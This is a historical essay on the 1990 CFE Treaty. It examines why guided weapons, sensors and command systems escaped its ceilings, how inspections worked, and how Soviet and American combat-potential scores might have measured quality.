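Equal ceilings would end the Warsaw Pact's numerical lead in tanks but let NATO keep its better tanks. On 20 July 1989, the Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held a workshop that considered why the Soviet military might accept such terms. Pilat and Garrity (1990) summarised the discussion in *The Soviet Union*. The speakers on the agenda all came from American institutions, including the CIA and the RAND Corporation, so their explanations were informed guesses by outsiders.

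One possibility is that the Soviet lead in numbers had lost much of its value. Soviet strategy called for a fast offensive that broke deep into NATO's territory at the outset, and the generals may have decided that they could no longer do this even with their existing numbers. Some of the equipment they were offering to give up may have been losing its usefulness anyway.

Pilat and Garrity also describe a "reverse Faustian bargain" between the generals and the politicians. Faust enjoyed his rewards first and suffered for them later, whereas the Soviet military would accept cuts first and get better weapons once a reformed economy could supply them. The generals could agree to this without being optimistic about the reforms, because their alternatives were so poor.

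One group at the workshop concluded that the Soviet Union wanted a pause in which to give up old equipment and modernise its industry before competing on quality. Meanwhile, arms control and a friendlier political mood would slow Western technological progress. With smaller but better-equipped forces, the Soviet Union might even gain an advantage.

Another group thought this described a clever strategy that Gorbachev was not following. He and his colleagues had come to believe that decades of military build-up had only provoked richer countries into competing. They did not expect to win a high-technology race later, and hoped to slow it so they would not have to take part. The generals might still have wanted a pause, but they no longer controlled policy. They had publicly opposed the kind of unilateral cuts that Gorbachev announced in December 1988.

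The Soviet and East German documents suggest that the first group was largely right about the soldiers and the second about the politicians. Yazov, Kessler, Siwicki and Kulikov all expected the competition to continue. In November 1987 Yazov said he did not want a huge army, but one with the most modern weapons. Kessler planned to improve the quality of East Germany's forces without enlarging them. Siwicki called for parity in quality, and Kulikov planned to re-equip every branch.

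Shakhnazarov wanted to end the build-up of conventional forces. He argued that it was unnecessary because nuclear weapons already protected the Soviet Union from direct attack. According to Western data, military spending per head in Eastern Europe was twice the level in most NATO countries, and he asked whether the Soviet Union wanted its allies to arm themselves into economic disaster. He also hoped that Soviet cuts would create public pressure on Western governments to make their own.

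Shakhnazarov's reasons differ somewhat from those the second group attributes to Gorbachev. He wrote about the cost of the arms race and the protection that nuclear weapons gave, and did not predict that the Soviet Union would lose on technology. He was also only one adviser. But the leadership's budget decisions support the second group's reading. According to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, the General Staff had argued for more money and for military control over industrial priorities to match American technology. Under Gorbachev, the leadership was unwilling to provide the resources.

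That refusal made a successful pause unlikely, whatever the generals hoped. For a pause to succeed, they would have needed an industry that could mass-produce advanced electronics, and the ministers' complaints about prices, spare parts and slow production give little sign that the ministers expected one soon. But the ministers' discussions and Shakhnazarov's memo predate the CFE talks, which opened in March 1989, so they cannot show directly why any commander accepted the ceilings.

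The workshop participants agreed that the Soviet Union was trying to slow the West's military use of new technology. Pilat and Garrity advised Los Alamos to expect Soviet negotiators to keep seeking formal restrictions on it.

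## Why were these capabilities left out of the treaty?

The reasons for leaving out guided munitions, sensors and command systems must partly be inferred, because the negotiators argued mostly about platforms. The best-documented reason is that both alliances had agreed to deal first with forces that could launch a surprise attack or a large offensive, which NATO took to mean weapons that could seize and hold ground. NATO also had an interest in protecting its lead in technology, but it may never have had to defend that lead openly, because the Soviet Union concentrated its demands on aircraft and navies.

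Arguments over definitions explain little about why these capabilities were left out, because the two sides disagreed just as badly about some of the weapons they did limit. The difficulty of inspection is a good reason for leaving out munitions and software, but not large radar aircraft.

### A mandate about seizing ground

On 10 January 1989 the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed on a mandate for the talks. The text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, covers conventional armed forces based on land between the Atlantic and the Urals, including "conventional armaments and equipment". It excludes nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and naval forces, but not guns or aircraft that could deliver both nuclear and conventional weapons.

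This wording was broad enough to cover shells, missiles, radars and radios. The mandate also required the parties to exchange enough information for "a meaningful comparison of the capabilities of the forces involved". Nothing in the mandate prevented the negotiators from setting a ceiling on guided missiles or radar aircraft.

Under the mandate, negotiators would "initially" place "particular emphasis" on the forces most directly related to its three objectives, which the treaty's preamble later listed. The priority among these objectives was preventing surprise attack and large-scale offensives. The word "initially" left room to deal with other equipment later.

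NATO interpreted the instruction narrowly. When the talks opened in March 1989, it proposed ceilings on tanks, artillery and armoured personnel carriers, and said these would eliminate the danger of a surprise attack (Los Angeles Times, *East-West Conventional Arms Talks Start*). At first it resisted limits even on aircraft and helicopters. *A U.S. Agenda for the Conventional Forces Reduction Talks* (Heritage Foundation, 1989), which draws on interviews with US officials, reports that NATO resisted because it wanted the talks to first cover ground equipment that could seize and hold territory.

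The treaty's limit on armoured bridge-layers also supports this explanation. The State Department justified the limit by citing their use in large-scale offensives. Before the talks, observers expected NATO to propose cuts in bridging equipment. The negotiators were evidently willing to limit supporting equipment when they thought it mainly helped an attacker.

The US Senate's report on ratification, *The CFE Treaty*, and President Bush's letter both treat the Soviet lead in numbers as the problem to solve. Ceilings on numbers were an obvious remedy.

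### Do precision weapons help the defender?

Many people in NATO thought that guided anti-tank weapons made an invasion harder. So did supporters of "non-offensive defence", who believed each side should have forces able to stop an invasion but not to carry one out. Two soldiers hidden in a wood with a guided missile can destroy a tank but cannot cross open country and occupy a city. On this view, a treaty that reduced tanks without limiting the missiles would make both sides safer.

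The Warsaw Pact also treated anti-tank weapons as a counterweight to tanks. Its public claim of rough parity, like Yazov's private one, relied partly on NATO's anti-tank weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.

Helicopters were harder to classify. The Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies' *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reduction in Europe* describes a September 1988 meeting in Moscow where American and Soviet specialists discussed the coming talks. Some participants wanted to spare combat helicopters from major cuts because they were useful against tanks. Others wanted to limit them, as some writers on non-offensive defence had suggested. The treaty capped helicopters that could fire guided weapons, so usefulness against tanks was not enough to exempt a weapon.

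The Soviet objection concerned weapons with a much longer range. A missile that can hit an airfield or a launcher hundreds of kilometres away may destroy the other side's weapons before they are used, which favours whoever fires first.

Suppose two opposing forces have 100 launchers each, and each launcher can destroy an average of 0.77 targets, as in the networked force example. If one side fires first at the other's launchers, it destroys about 77. The remaining 23 can destroy about 18 in reply, so the side that fired first ends with 82 launchers against 23. With older weapons that destroy an average of 0.018 targets each, both sides would end with about 98 launchers, and firing first would gain almost nothing.

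The example assumes that each side can reach the other's launchers and that neither side hides or moves its own in time. Hiding or moving them would reduce the advantage, but a government would have to do so before it knew whether an attack was coming.

Jonathan Dean, who had led the US delegation at the earlier Vienna talks on force reductions, and Randall Forsberg, who headed the American institute that co-sponsored the seminar, agreed with the Soviet participants that deep-strike forces were destabilising and thought all countries should eventually eliminate them. But they were private experts, and they also told their hosts that Western governments were reluctant to negotiate cuts in air and naval forces.

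The two arguments are compatible because they concern different ranges. An anti-tank missile that flies a few kilometres can do little to an enemy that stays on its own side of the border. A missile that flies 300 km can open a surprise attack, even though it cannot occupy ground. The mandate's purpose is therefore a good reason for leaving out short-range anti-tank missiles, but a much weaker reason for leaving out long-range missiles, because that purpose included preventing surprise attack.

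### What the Warsaw Pact asked for

In *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian foreign and security policy*, Wilcox (2020) draws on Soviet documents from the papers of the official Vitaly Kataev. He concludes that the Soviet Union wanted to limit NATO's ability to carry out AirLand Battle and follow-on forces attack, and tried to do so mainly by limiting the aircraft that would make the strikes.

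**Strike aircraft.** Soviet officials claimed that NATO had 1,400 more strike aircraft than the Pact. In 1988 they offered to give up 20,000 tanks if NATO gave up 1,400 of these aircraft, or about 14 tanks for each aircraft. A military adviser to the Central Committee answered "Sure, why not" when an American visitor asked whether the Soviet Union would make the whole trade in one step.

The Soviet Union wanted to exempt its own air-defence fighters. Under draft instructions from January 1988, its delegation was to keep them out of the talks and, if NATO insisted on including them, to demand that naval aircraft be included too, even those on carriers. The Soviet definition of strike aircraft would have exempted about 7,000 Soviet planes, by NATO's count, but very few NATO planes, because aircraft such as the F-16 attacked both ground and air targets.

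At NATO's summit in May 1989, President Bush agreed that the treaty should cover aircraft and helicopters, and NATO adopted this position in July. Britain and France were unhappy because they had wanted to leave aircraft for later talks. NATO insisted on counting both fighters and attack aircraft, since even a fighter could be fitted with bombs, and the treaty counted both with few exceptions.

The Soviet Union thus got a ceiling on aircraft but lost most of the exemption it wanted. The ceiling of 6,800 was far above the 3,977 combat aircraft NATO counted for itself in 1988. The two figures use different definitions, but such a high limit was unlikely to much affect NATO's plans to strike the second wave.

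**Naval forces.** The Soviet Union failed to get navies into the mandate but kept asking for limits on them. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze raised the subject when the talks opened, and Gorbachev raised it with Bush at their Malta summit in December 1989. NATO refused because the United States had naval commitments around the world and NATO depended on the US Navy to bring reinforcements across the Atlantic.

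This refusal also protected some precision weapons from limits. At the Moscow seminar, several Soviet participants wanted to control sea-launched cruise missiles, which could attack targets on land. One documented reason the CFE talks did not cover these missiles is that the mandate excluded naval forces.

The Soviet military tried to exploit the exclusion. It transferred aircraft from the air force to the navy, and Shevardnadze complained in October 1990 that "hundreds" had simply been repainted in naval colours. Defence Minister Yazov confirmed the transfers and said they were meant to force the Americans to negotiate about naval forces. The transfers did not achieve this. The political declaration accompanying the treaty limited land-based naval aircraft, most of which were on the Soviet side, but did not limit NATO's carrier aircraft.

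**Weapons that could carry nuclear warheads.** In June 1986 the Warsaw Pact proposed including nuclear weapons with ranges of up to 1,000 km. NATO wanted the talks to exclude both nuclear weapons and dual-capable weapons, which could deliver either nuclear or conventional warheads. Marshal Akhromeyev told American commanders in December 1987 that excluding dual-capable weapons would remove all combat aircraft and all artillery of 155 mm or more, and asked what would be left to discuss. The mandate was a compromise that included the guns and aircraft but left out their nuclear weapons.

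**Personnel and stored equipment.** The Pact also asked for limits on troops and on equipment in storage. The ceilings covered stored equipment, but negotiators dropped the limits on troops in the summer of 1990. In a declaration held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, the signatories promised only that they would not increase their authorised peacetime strength during later talks on troops.

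The Soviet draft instructions that Wilcox describes contain no demand for limits on guided munitions, sensors or command systems. Press accounts of the Warsaw Pact's opening proposal mention no such demand either, although the proposal's reference to "other land weapons" could have covered some missiles.

Soviet specialists raised related ideas in unofficial meetings. At a conference in Moscow in October 1988, some wanted to ban tactical surface-to-surface missiles, and there was some support for moving large ammunition stocks away from the front. But one leading Soviet participant wanted to leave reconnaissance aircraft out of the talks. If his government had agreed, the treaty would have covered even fewer sensors.

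### NATO's interest in its own technology

NATO relied on technology to offset the Pact's numbers, and its leaders did not intend to give this up when the talks began. In May 1989 they declared that NATO's nuclear and conventional forces would "continue to be kept up-to-date where necessary", according to a document published by the United Nations. The Heritage Foundation thought that equal ceilings would greatly improve Western Europe's security, as long as its armies continued to field modern forces.

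These statements show that NATO wanted to modernise, but not that it refused a Soviet request to limit new technology. Its documented refusals concerned navies and short-range nuclear forces, and its reasons for rejecting naval limits had little to do with a lead in electronics. It is reasonable to infer from NATO's interests that it kept guided weapons out of the treaty to protect its lead. The evidence is stronger that the Soviet Union tried to protect its air-defence fighters, because written instructions exist.

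The Soviet Union also had reasons not to press for limits on quality. In the summer of 1988 a Communist Party conference directed that defence development should from then on be "predominantly" qualitative, in both technology and the composition of the armed forces. When the Pact ministers met that July, they worried that reductions might start a new arms race, according to the Center for History and New Media's introduction to their discussion. A ban on better weapons would have slowed NATO, but it would also have stopped the Soviet Union from building the smaller, more modern army that Yazov wanted.

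A cap on strike aircraft, if it had worked, would have weakened NATO's new concept of follow-on forces attack without restricting Soviet research, and both sides already knew how to count aircraft. This may be why the Soviet Union tried to limit the concept by capping the platforms it relied on, but no Soviet document cited by Wilcox gives that explanation.

### Two sets of figures

Before the talks, each alliance published an estimate of both sides' forces, NATO in November 1988 and the Pact in late January 1989. The Los Angeles Times printed the two estimates together in *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*.

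| Category | Pact's count: Pact / NATO | NATO's count: Pact / NATO | CFE ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 59,470 / 30,690 | 51,500 / 16,424 | Yes |
| Artillery | 71,560 / 57,060 | 43,400 / 14,458 | Yes |
| Combat aircraft | 10,659 / 11,205 | 8,250 / 3,977 | Yes |
| Helicopters | 2,785 / 5,270 | 3,700 / 2,419 | Attack helicopters only |
| Anti-tank weapons | 11,465 / 18,070 | 44,200 / 18,240 | No |
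| Personnel | 3,573,100 / 3,660,230 | 3,090,000 / 2,213,593 | No |

According to the Pact's figures, NATO had about 1.6 times as many anti-tank weapons as the Pact, while according to NATO's figures, the Pact had about 2.4 times as many as NATO. The two sides' totals for NATO's weapons were less than 1% apart, but NATO's total for the Pact's weapons was nearly four times the Pact's own.

Neither side's published explanation accounts for this gap. NATO may have counted missile launchers mounted on infantry fighting vehicles while the Pact did not, but that difference would normally have produced different totals for NATO's weapons too. Either the Pact applied a narrower definition to its own forces, one side had the wrong number, or two different definitions happened to produce the same total for NATO.

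Other gaps are easier to explain. The Pact counted artillery of 75 mm and above, while NATO counted only 100 mm and above and had many guns between the two sizes. The Pact also counted NATO's Bradley infantry fighting vehicle as a tank but left out its own infantry fighting vehicles. NATO left out stored weapons, naval forces and, in its personnel figures, air forces. The Pact's ministers argued that land, air, air-defence and naval forces reinforced one another, so only a count of all four could show the real balance. This was a fair point about force multipliers, and it also allowed the Pact to count NATO's larger navies.

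The disagreement over anti-tank weapons cannot by itself explain why they had no ceiling. The two sides also disagreed about who was ahead in combat aircraft and helicopters, and US officials could not explain the Pact's figure for NATO's helicopters at all. Yet the treaty capped combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

Equal ceilings made the quarrel less important. Two sides that must both come down to 20,000 tanks can do so without agreeing on how many each had at the start, as long as they share a definition of a tank and each state makes an honest declaration that can be checked. By early 1989 neither side wanted to repeat the earlier Vienna talks, which had stalled over numbers. Shevardnadze said that January that figures "should not become an obstacle to politics".

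### What inspectors could see

The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* gave teams of up to nine inspectors the right to visit declared military sites and check the weapons there. They could bring binoculars, cameras, tape measures, torches and laptop computers. In most cases, they were allowed only enough access to equipment to count it and identify its type, model or version by sight.

Inspectors could enter any building that regularly held treaty-limited equipment. Their escorts could keep them out of any other building whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two metres wide. Britain included this rule in its *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991*. The rule makes sense for tanks, which cannot fit through such a door, but it would not work for guided shells, computers or crates of anti-tank missiles, which can.

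The rules on containers had a similar effect. Escorts could refuse to open any container that measured less than two metres in any dimension, so a long missile could stay hidden if its crate was narrow. They could also cover sensitive equipment and restrict access to "sensitive points". In each case they had to declare whether any of the listed vehicles, guns or aircraft were inside, but not whether there were munitions or electronics.

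Inspectors could ask to search areas of up to 65 square kilometres outside declared sites, but the inspected state could refuse. A hidden store of missiles would therefore have been much harder to find than a hidden tank regiment. Software would have been even harder to find, because inspectors had no right to examine what a computer was running, and a state could copy a program after they left.

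Factories might have been a better place to count munitions, because every missile has to leave one. At the Moscow seminar, some Americans worried that factories inside the treaty area could produce extra weapons and quickly send them to the forces. The participants discussed reporting production figures and storing new equipment near the factories. The US government also proposed monitoring production, but dropped the idea after its allies objected. The protocol's list of sites that a state could not refuse to open includes military units, storage sites, repair units and airfields, but no factories.

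The order of events gives reason to doubt that inspection rules decided what the treaty would count. By the summer of 1989 the two sides had agreed on the numbers of tanks and armoured troop carriers, but neither had proposed a full plan for verification. In an interview published in *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, the American negotiator Lynn Hansen said that a month before the signing the negotiators still had not settled exactly what an inspection would cover. He and a Soviet colleague wrote the final parts of the protocol in a New York hotel room. The two-metre door rule therefore came late and suited categories the negotiators had already chosen.

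However, they had known since January 1989 that any agreement would need strict inspections, and this may have discouraged them from proposing limits on small or invisible items. Neither Hansen nor Grinevsky confirms this in these interviews.

Some force multipliers would have been fairly easy to inspect. Inspectors could already have the doors opened on look-alikes that carried anti-tank missiles, to check that there was no room for an infantry squad, so counting these vehicles against a ceiling would have required little extra work. Inspectors could also look inside certain helicopters to check that a state had removed the equipment for guided weapons, which is harder than counting large radar aircraft, such as the E-3, on a runway.

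The states also chose some of the limits on inspection themselves. They wrote rules that let them cover equipment and close doors in order to keep military secrets, including details of the electronics that made their weapons effective. Capping sensors or guided munitions would have required them to reveal more about the technology they most wanted to protect.

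## Could quality have been counted?

Military planners on both sides already put numbers on quality. The Soviet General Staff gave each weapon a combat potential coefficient, which rated it against a reference weapon so that planners could add up different kinds of weapons. The US Army had similar scores. In principle, the CFE negotiators could have capped each side's total score instead of its number of tanks, or kept the ceilings on numbers and also restricted specific technologies.

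### The Soviet scores

*Combat Potentials of the Armament and Combat Equipment of the Ground Forces* (McMahon, 1980) is an update for the CIA's director on two secret Soviet tables from 1977, with a translation of both. The General Staff officers who wrote the tables told a CIA source that they had calculated the scores by computer and were still using them in 1980. The source could not find out what went into the equations.

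The reference weapon was the T-55, an ageing Soviet medium tank, with a score of 1.00. The officers rated every other weapon, including aircraft, against it.

| Weapon | Soviet score | Under the CFE Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| T-34 tank with 85 mm gun | 0.49 | One tank |
| T-55 tank | 1.00 | One tank |
| American M60A1 tank | 1.10 | One tank |
| T-72 tank | 1.50 | One tank |
| West German Leopard 2 tank | 2.40 | One tank |
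| XM-1, prototype of the American M-1 tank | 2.50 | One tank |
| NATO personnel carrier without anti-tank missiles | 0.10 | One armoured combat vehicle |
| NATO personnel carrier with anti-tank missiles | 0.50 | No ceiling if it could not carry a squad |
| Soviet BMP infantry fighting vehicle | 0.80 | One armoured combat vehicle |
| American TOW anti-tank missile system | 0.95 | No ceiling |
| MiG-21bis fighter | 2.6 | One combat aircraft |
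| F-111A strike aircraft | 4.8 | One combat aircraft |

The CIA's *Preliminary Exploitation of a Soviet Document* (1977) concluded that Soviet officers had probably compiled the tables to score war games. Its analysts inferred from the pattern of scores that firepower mattered most, followed by survivability and then mobility. Accurate long-range fire raised a score more than a bigger gun did. The M60A2, a tank that could fire a guided missile through its barrel, scored 2.20, twice the M60A1's score. A towed 203 mm howitzer scored 0.62, while a 152 mm one scored 0.71.

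The scores therefore reflected several improvements that the treaty's limits later did not. The M60A3 scored 1.40, 27% more than the M60A1, although the treaty counted each as one M-60. The Soviets valued a personnel carrier five times as highly if it had anti-tank missiles, but replacing the squad's seats with missiles could remove it from the treaty's count.

To score a division, Soviet planners multiplied the number of each type of weapon by its coefficient and added the results. A motorised rifle division with T-55s and BMPs came to 651 points. A US armoured division came to 803, a West German tank division to 825, and the strongest Soviet division on the list to 842. These totals cover only equipment. The CIA noted that they evidently exclude training and how many of a division's posts were filled.

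### The American scores

The US Army's best-known method used weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values, usually shortened to WEI/WUV. It had two steps. Analysts first rated each weapon against a reference weapon of the same kind, comparing tanks with tanks and howitzers with howitzers. They then multiplied the result for each category by a weight and added the categories together:

Unit's value = sum over all categories of (category weight × number of weapons × average index)

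The index depends partly on things engineers can measure, such as range and armour. The category weight is harder to defend, because it determines how many howitzers are worth one tank. Instead of choosing such values by judgement alone, analysts could simulate battles and work out how much each weapon contributed. Holter's *A Method for Determining Individual and Combined Weapons Effectiveness Measures* describes a study that did this for American and Soviet forces in Western Europe around 1976.

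None of these methods became a firm standard even within the US Army. *Correlation of Forces* (Hogg, 1993), a study by a US Army major, found that the Army still had no standardised and realistic way to compare two forces. According to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), staff officers informally relied on tables in student workbooks from the Army's Command and General Staff College. The 1999 edition used effectiveness indices, but the college stopped updating the workbooks a few years later. Twenty-two governments would have found it even harder to agree on a method.

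### Equal numbers, unequal scores

The Soviet coefficients show how much two forces can differ in quality when the treaty counts them as equal. Each of the three invented forces below has 300 tanks, 300 armoured combat vehicles and 100 artillery pieces.

| | Older Soviet force | Newer Soviet force | Newer NATO force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tanks | T-55: 300 points | T-72: 450 points | Leopard 2: 720 points |
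| 300 armoured combat vehicles | BTR carrier: 30 | BMP: 240 | West German Marder: 135 |
| 100 artillery pieces | Towed 152 mm howitzer: 71 | Self-propelled 152 mm howitzer: 86 | Self-propelled 155 mm howitzer: 90 |
| CFE count | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Total score | 401 | 776 | 945 |

The NATO force has about 2.4 times the score of the older Soviet force but only 1.2 times that of the newer one. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from comparing old equipment with new, and a state could close much of it by modernising within its ceilings. Adding 200 TOW launchers outside the ceilings would raise the NATO force's score by 190 points, to almost 1.5 times that of the newer Soviet force.

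Soviet officers had made similar calculations for whole divisions. Perventsev and Sokolov (1968), in *Determining the Balance of Forces in Ground Forces Large Units*, a secret article for senior officers, complained that when a force had twice as many tanks as its enemy but only a third as much heavy artillery, its staff might be unable to tell which side was stronger. They ran a computer model of a battle between a Soviet division and various Western ones, and used the results to rate each type of division. In one example, 18 Soviet motorised rifle divisions face eight NATO divisions, a ratio of 2.25 to 1. After weighting, the Soviet lead falls to 1.75 to 1. In another, each side has 16 such divisions, and NATO comes out about 5% stronger.

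Some of those divisions had nuclear weapons, so their ratings would not suit a treaty on conventional forces. But the model's ratings of NATO's divisions also counted their many anti-tank missiles and rocket launchers. These weapons caused most of the Soviet tank losses, and the CFE Treaty would leave them out.

### A ceiling measured in points

Suppose the treaty had limited each side to 20,000 points of tanks, with a T-55 counting as one point, instead of 20,000 tanks. Each side could then have kept 20,000 T-55s, about 13,300 T-72s or about 8,300 Leopard 2s. It could still have modernised, but each better tank would have used up more of its allowance.

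Inspectors could have checked much of this without new powers, because they could already identify a tank's model by sight. But they would have missed improvements not visible from the outside, such as a new aiming computer or better ammunition.

NATO would probably have refused. By its own count, it had about 16,400 tanks before the talks. Replacing them all with Leopard 2s would have brought its total to about 39,400 points, nearly twice the allowance. The Soviet Union had more reason to be interested, since its ministers complained in private that NATO's tanks were better. But it too wanted a smaller army with modern weapons, and under its own scores each of those weapons would have used up more of the allowance.

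The two sides would also have argued over the scores. Under a points ceiling, a state can keep more weapons if the treaty rates them low, so each side would have wanted low scores for its own weapons and high scores for the other's. Soviet officers had privately rated the Leopard 2 and the XM-1 above every tank then in Soviet service, and Soviet negotiators would readily have used those ratings, while NATO's negotiators would have had a reason to argue for a high T-72 score.

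Changing the weights can reverse a result. In the example above, the newer Soviet force has the better armoured combat vehicles by the Soviet scores. If negotiators tripled the weight of that category, the Soviet force would lead by 1,256 points to 1,215. Nobody can say which weight is correct without first agreeing on what sort of battle the forces would fight.

Any fixed table would also contain mistakes that a state could exploit. The Soviet table rates the T-10M, an obsolete heavy tank, at 1.51, slightly above the T-72, and the CIA could find no obvious reason for this. Under a points ceiling, a state could scrap an old T-10M and field a new T-72 in its place.

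Secrecy was another obstacle. To agree on how much better one tank was than another, the two sides would have had to discuss how well each tank's armour resisted shells and how often its gun hit its target. The sparse data they exchanged under the treaty revealed neither.

### Why one score is not enough

Shcherbakov, a Soviet colonel, objected to a single score on military grounds. In *Determining the Balance of Forces and Means*, a reply to Perventsev and Sokolov that the CIA translated in 1976, he accepted that coefficients are useful for comparing similar weapons. But he argued that a single figure for a division combines weapons that do different jobs, such as striking deep behind the front and fighting at close range, and doesn't show a commander where his troops are weak. He thought that what mattered most depended on the task. Anti-tank weapons mattered most when stopping a tank attack,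 for example, and artillery, aircraft and ground divisions in a non-nuclear war.

The figures in Perventsev and Sokolov's own article support him. They rated one version of a US armoured division as worth 1.51 Soviet tank divisions equipped with the R-30 missile, or 1.20 equipped with the R-70, and one R-70 division as worth 1.10 R-30 divisions. If these were measurements on one scale, like weights in kilograms, the American division would be worth 1.20 × 1.10, or 1.32, R-30 divisions. The model gives 1.51 because a division's value depends partly on its opponent.

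A weapon's value also varies with terrain and weather, and a treaty covering the area from the Atlantic to the Urals could not give it a different score for each place and season.

Networks are the hardest thing to score, because their value depends on what they connect. In the earlier example of a networked force, 100 launchers with guided weapons could expect to destroy 76.8 targets. If a radar is what lets that force find 60% of its targets instead of 30%, the radar adds 38.4 of those kills. The same radar would add only 3.8 kills to a force with ten launchers and guided weapons, and 4.8 to one with 100 launchers and unguided weapons. A score based on the first force would therefore be eight to ten times too high for the other two. This problem doesn't arise in the Soviet equipment tables, because they don't list surveillance radars, radios or command posts.

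Perventsev and Sokolov had found a partial solution by scoring a whole division at once. They ran their model first with instant communications and then with realistic radio communications, which increased losses when commanders lost control of their troops. Allowing for communications raised the rating of one version of the West German tank division from 1.22 to 1.43 Soviet divisions, an increase of 17%. This method could put a value on communications, but only within a model of a particular battle. The two officers warned that staffs must recalculate the ratings whenever a division's equipment changed. A treaty that used such ratings would have needed an agreed computer model, and each side would have had to reveal how well its radios worked.

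GAO, the US Congress's auditor, similarly warned American officials that numerical methods in general were useful only when they embodied expert judgement and did not replace it. A general staff can accept that limit because it can overrule a score it does not believe, but a treaty ceiling has to produce the same answer for two governments that distrust each other.

Russian planners have probably kept the scores but put more weight on particular tasks. In *Russian Assessments and Applications of the Correlation of Forces and Means*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Reach, Kilambi and Cozad (2020) conclude that Russia probably still uses combat potential values to compare its forces with NATO's. A General Staff research centre derives these values partly by asking experts. But the most important comparison for Russian planners is between NATO's ability to build up its forces and carry out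 precision strikes from the air and sea, and Russia's ability to disrupt them. A US Army bulletin, Red Diamond (2025), also describes the Russian calculation as more than a comparison of equipment.

This is close to what Shcherbakov wanted, and it gives proper weight to precision weapons and the systems that support them. But it would be no easier to write into a treaty, because the answer depends on war plans, warning time and the defender's skill, and neither side would let the other inspect its war plans.

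### Limits on particular technologies

A treaty can limit quality without measuring it, by restricting particular weapons or activities. Such qualitative limits apply to what weapons can do, or to their modernisation, rather than to how many there are. Krause (1991), in *Post-Helsinki Conventional Arms Control*, proposed a series of these limits for the negotiations expected to follow the CFE Treaty. He had presented an early version to a NATO task force that April.

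Krause thought that the CFE Treaty might fail to keep the balance stable if one side modernised faster, and he cited SALT I as a precedent. That 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of nuclear missile launchers but allowed each missile to become more accurate and carry several warheads. Americans then began to fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles.

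His proposals had four steps, each further from what existing treaties did.

Under an information exchange, states would first tell one another how many treaty-limited weapons they were producing, where they planned to deploy them and which older ones they would replace. This would have given warning of changes such as the replacement of M60s with M-1s. It would have revealed little about munitions or networks unless the states extended it beyond treaty-limited equipment, and it would not have limited what they could buy.

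Inspectors would have had little to do at this stage, because states would disclose the information themselves. NATO governments had the least to lose, since they already published much of it. Even so, during the CFE talks some allies had objected to the American proposal to monitor production. Krause thought governments would probably accept more openness only if it also covered factories in the continental United States, which lay outside the treaty area.

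**Restricting deployment and modernisation.** The second step would have had the most direct effect on force multipliers. States could ban a new weapon, limit how many of them they fielded, or restrict improvements to the guns, missiles or armour of existing weapons. Krause listed these candidates:

- stealth aircraft;
- hypervelocity guided missiles;
- "smart" missiles;
- defences against tactical ballistic missiles;
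- mobile air defences;
- guns and other weapons using "futuristic" technologies, such as directed energy;
- tactical missile launchers;
- new air-to-surface missiles.

He did not think any of them was destabilising in itself, and some might even help keep the peace. Much depended on where a state deployed them and how its neighbours saw them. He suggested NATO could begin by promising not to be the first to modernise certain types of aircraft, helicopters or tanks with new weaponry.

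The list would have covered many of the guided weapons that the CFE Treaty omitted, but no reconnaissance aircraft, data links or command systems. NATO could have kept to every restriction and still bought JSTARS, its planned radar aircraft for tracking tank columns, and connected it to the weapons it already had.

Inspectors could have recognised a stealth aircraft by its shape, but a new missile on an old aircraft would have been much harder to police. They also could not have told by looking at an American rocket launcher whether it was going to fire ordinary rockets or ATACMS missiles. Krause admitted that the difficulties of verifying most modernisation limits were "extreme", especially for improvements to existing platforms. He still considered uncontrolled modernisation too dangerous to ignore, which is a reason to want a limit but does not make one easier to verify.

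The United States would have been the most likely to refuse. It had just relied on advanced weapons in the Gulf War, and Krause acknowledged that it would want to keep its lead over countries outside Europe. He hoped the cost of new weapons might persuade governments to accept some restraint. Adjusted for inflation, an M-1 tank cost three times as much as an M-60, while the Soviet tables rated the M-1's prototype at only about 2.3 times the M60A1. The expense gave finance ministries a reason to support a limit, though they could also save money by buying fewer tanks.

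**Limiting production.** Krause next considered ceilings on how many treaty-limited weapons a state could make. These would have eased American worries about Soviet tank factories, which produced 3,500 tanks in 1988 and 1,300 in 1990. They would also have slowed the replacement of old platforms with new ones. But they would have limited the supply of guided munitions only if states had extended them to missiles and shells.

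Inspectors could have counted missiles as they left the factory, but they would have had to inspect factories in North America and Soviet Asia as well. Krause thought the United States was unlikely to limit production of weapons it needed elsewhere, such as stealth aircraft. Arms exporters would also have lost sales, and Czechoslovakia was already asking for financial help in return for giving up arms sales.

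**Limiting tests.** The last step, which Krause left for the more distant future, would have restricted tests of prototypes or particular components. He thought it was "virtually impossible" to limit what researchers studied, how much money they received or how armed forces used civilian technology. Tests were more practical to limit because a new missile has to be flight-tested before an army can rely on it.

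Other governments might have observed such flights from a distance, but not a software test in a laboratory or a test of a data link between two aircraft on a routine flight. A testing limit would therefore have slowed new missiles more than the networks that directed them. It would also have delayed the modern weapons the Soviet military was counting on to make up for having fewer tanks, so Moscow had as much reason as Washington to refuse it.

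## What happened to the uncounted capabilities after 1990?

NATO and Russia never agreed to the limits on modernisation Krause had proposed, and the capabilities outside the CFE ceilings kept growing. Most of the weapons NATO dropped on Bosnia in 1995 were guided. Russia spent the next two decades developing its own long-range precision weapons, and in Ukraine both armies now depend on drones of a kind no army had in 1990. The treaty collapsed in stages between 2007 and 2023, mainly because of disputes over territory and alliances.

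### Guided weapons over Bosnia and Kosovo

In 1995 NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in Operation Deliberate Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deliberate Force* reports that NATO aircraft released 1,026 munitions, of which 708, or 69%, were precision-guided. *Operation Deliberate Force in Bosnia, 1995* puts the total at 1,070, which would make the share 66%. It also reports that only 8% of the weapons used in the 1991 Gulf War were guided. Most of the guided weapons used in Bosnia were laser-guided bombs.

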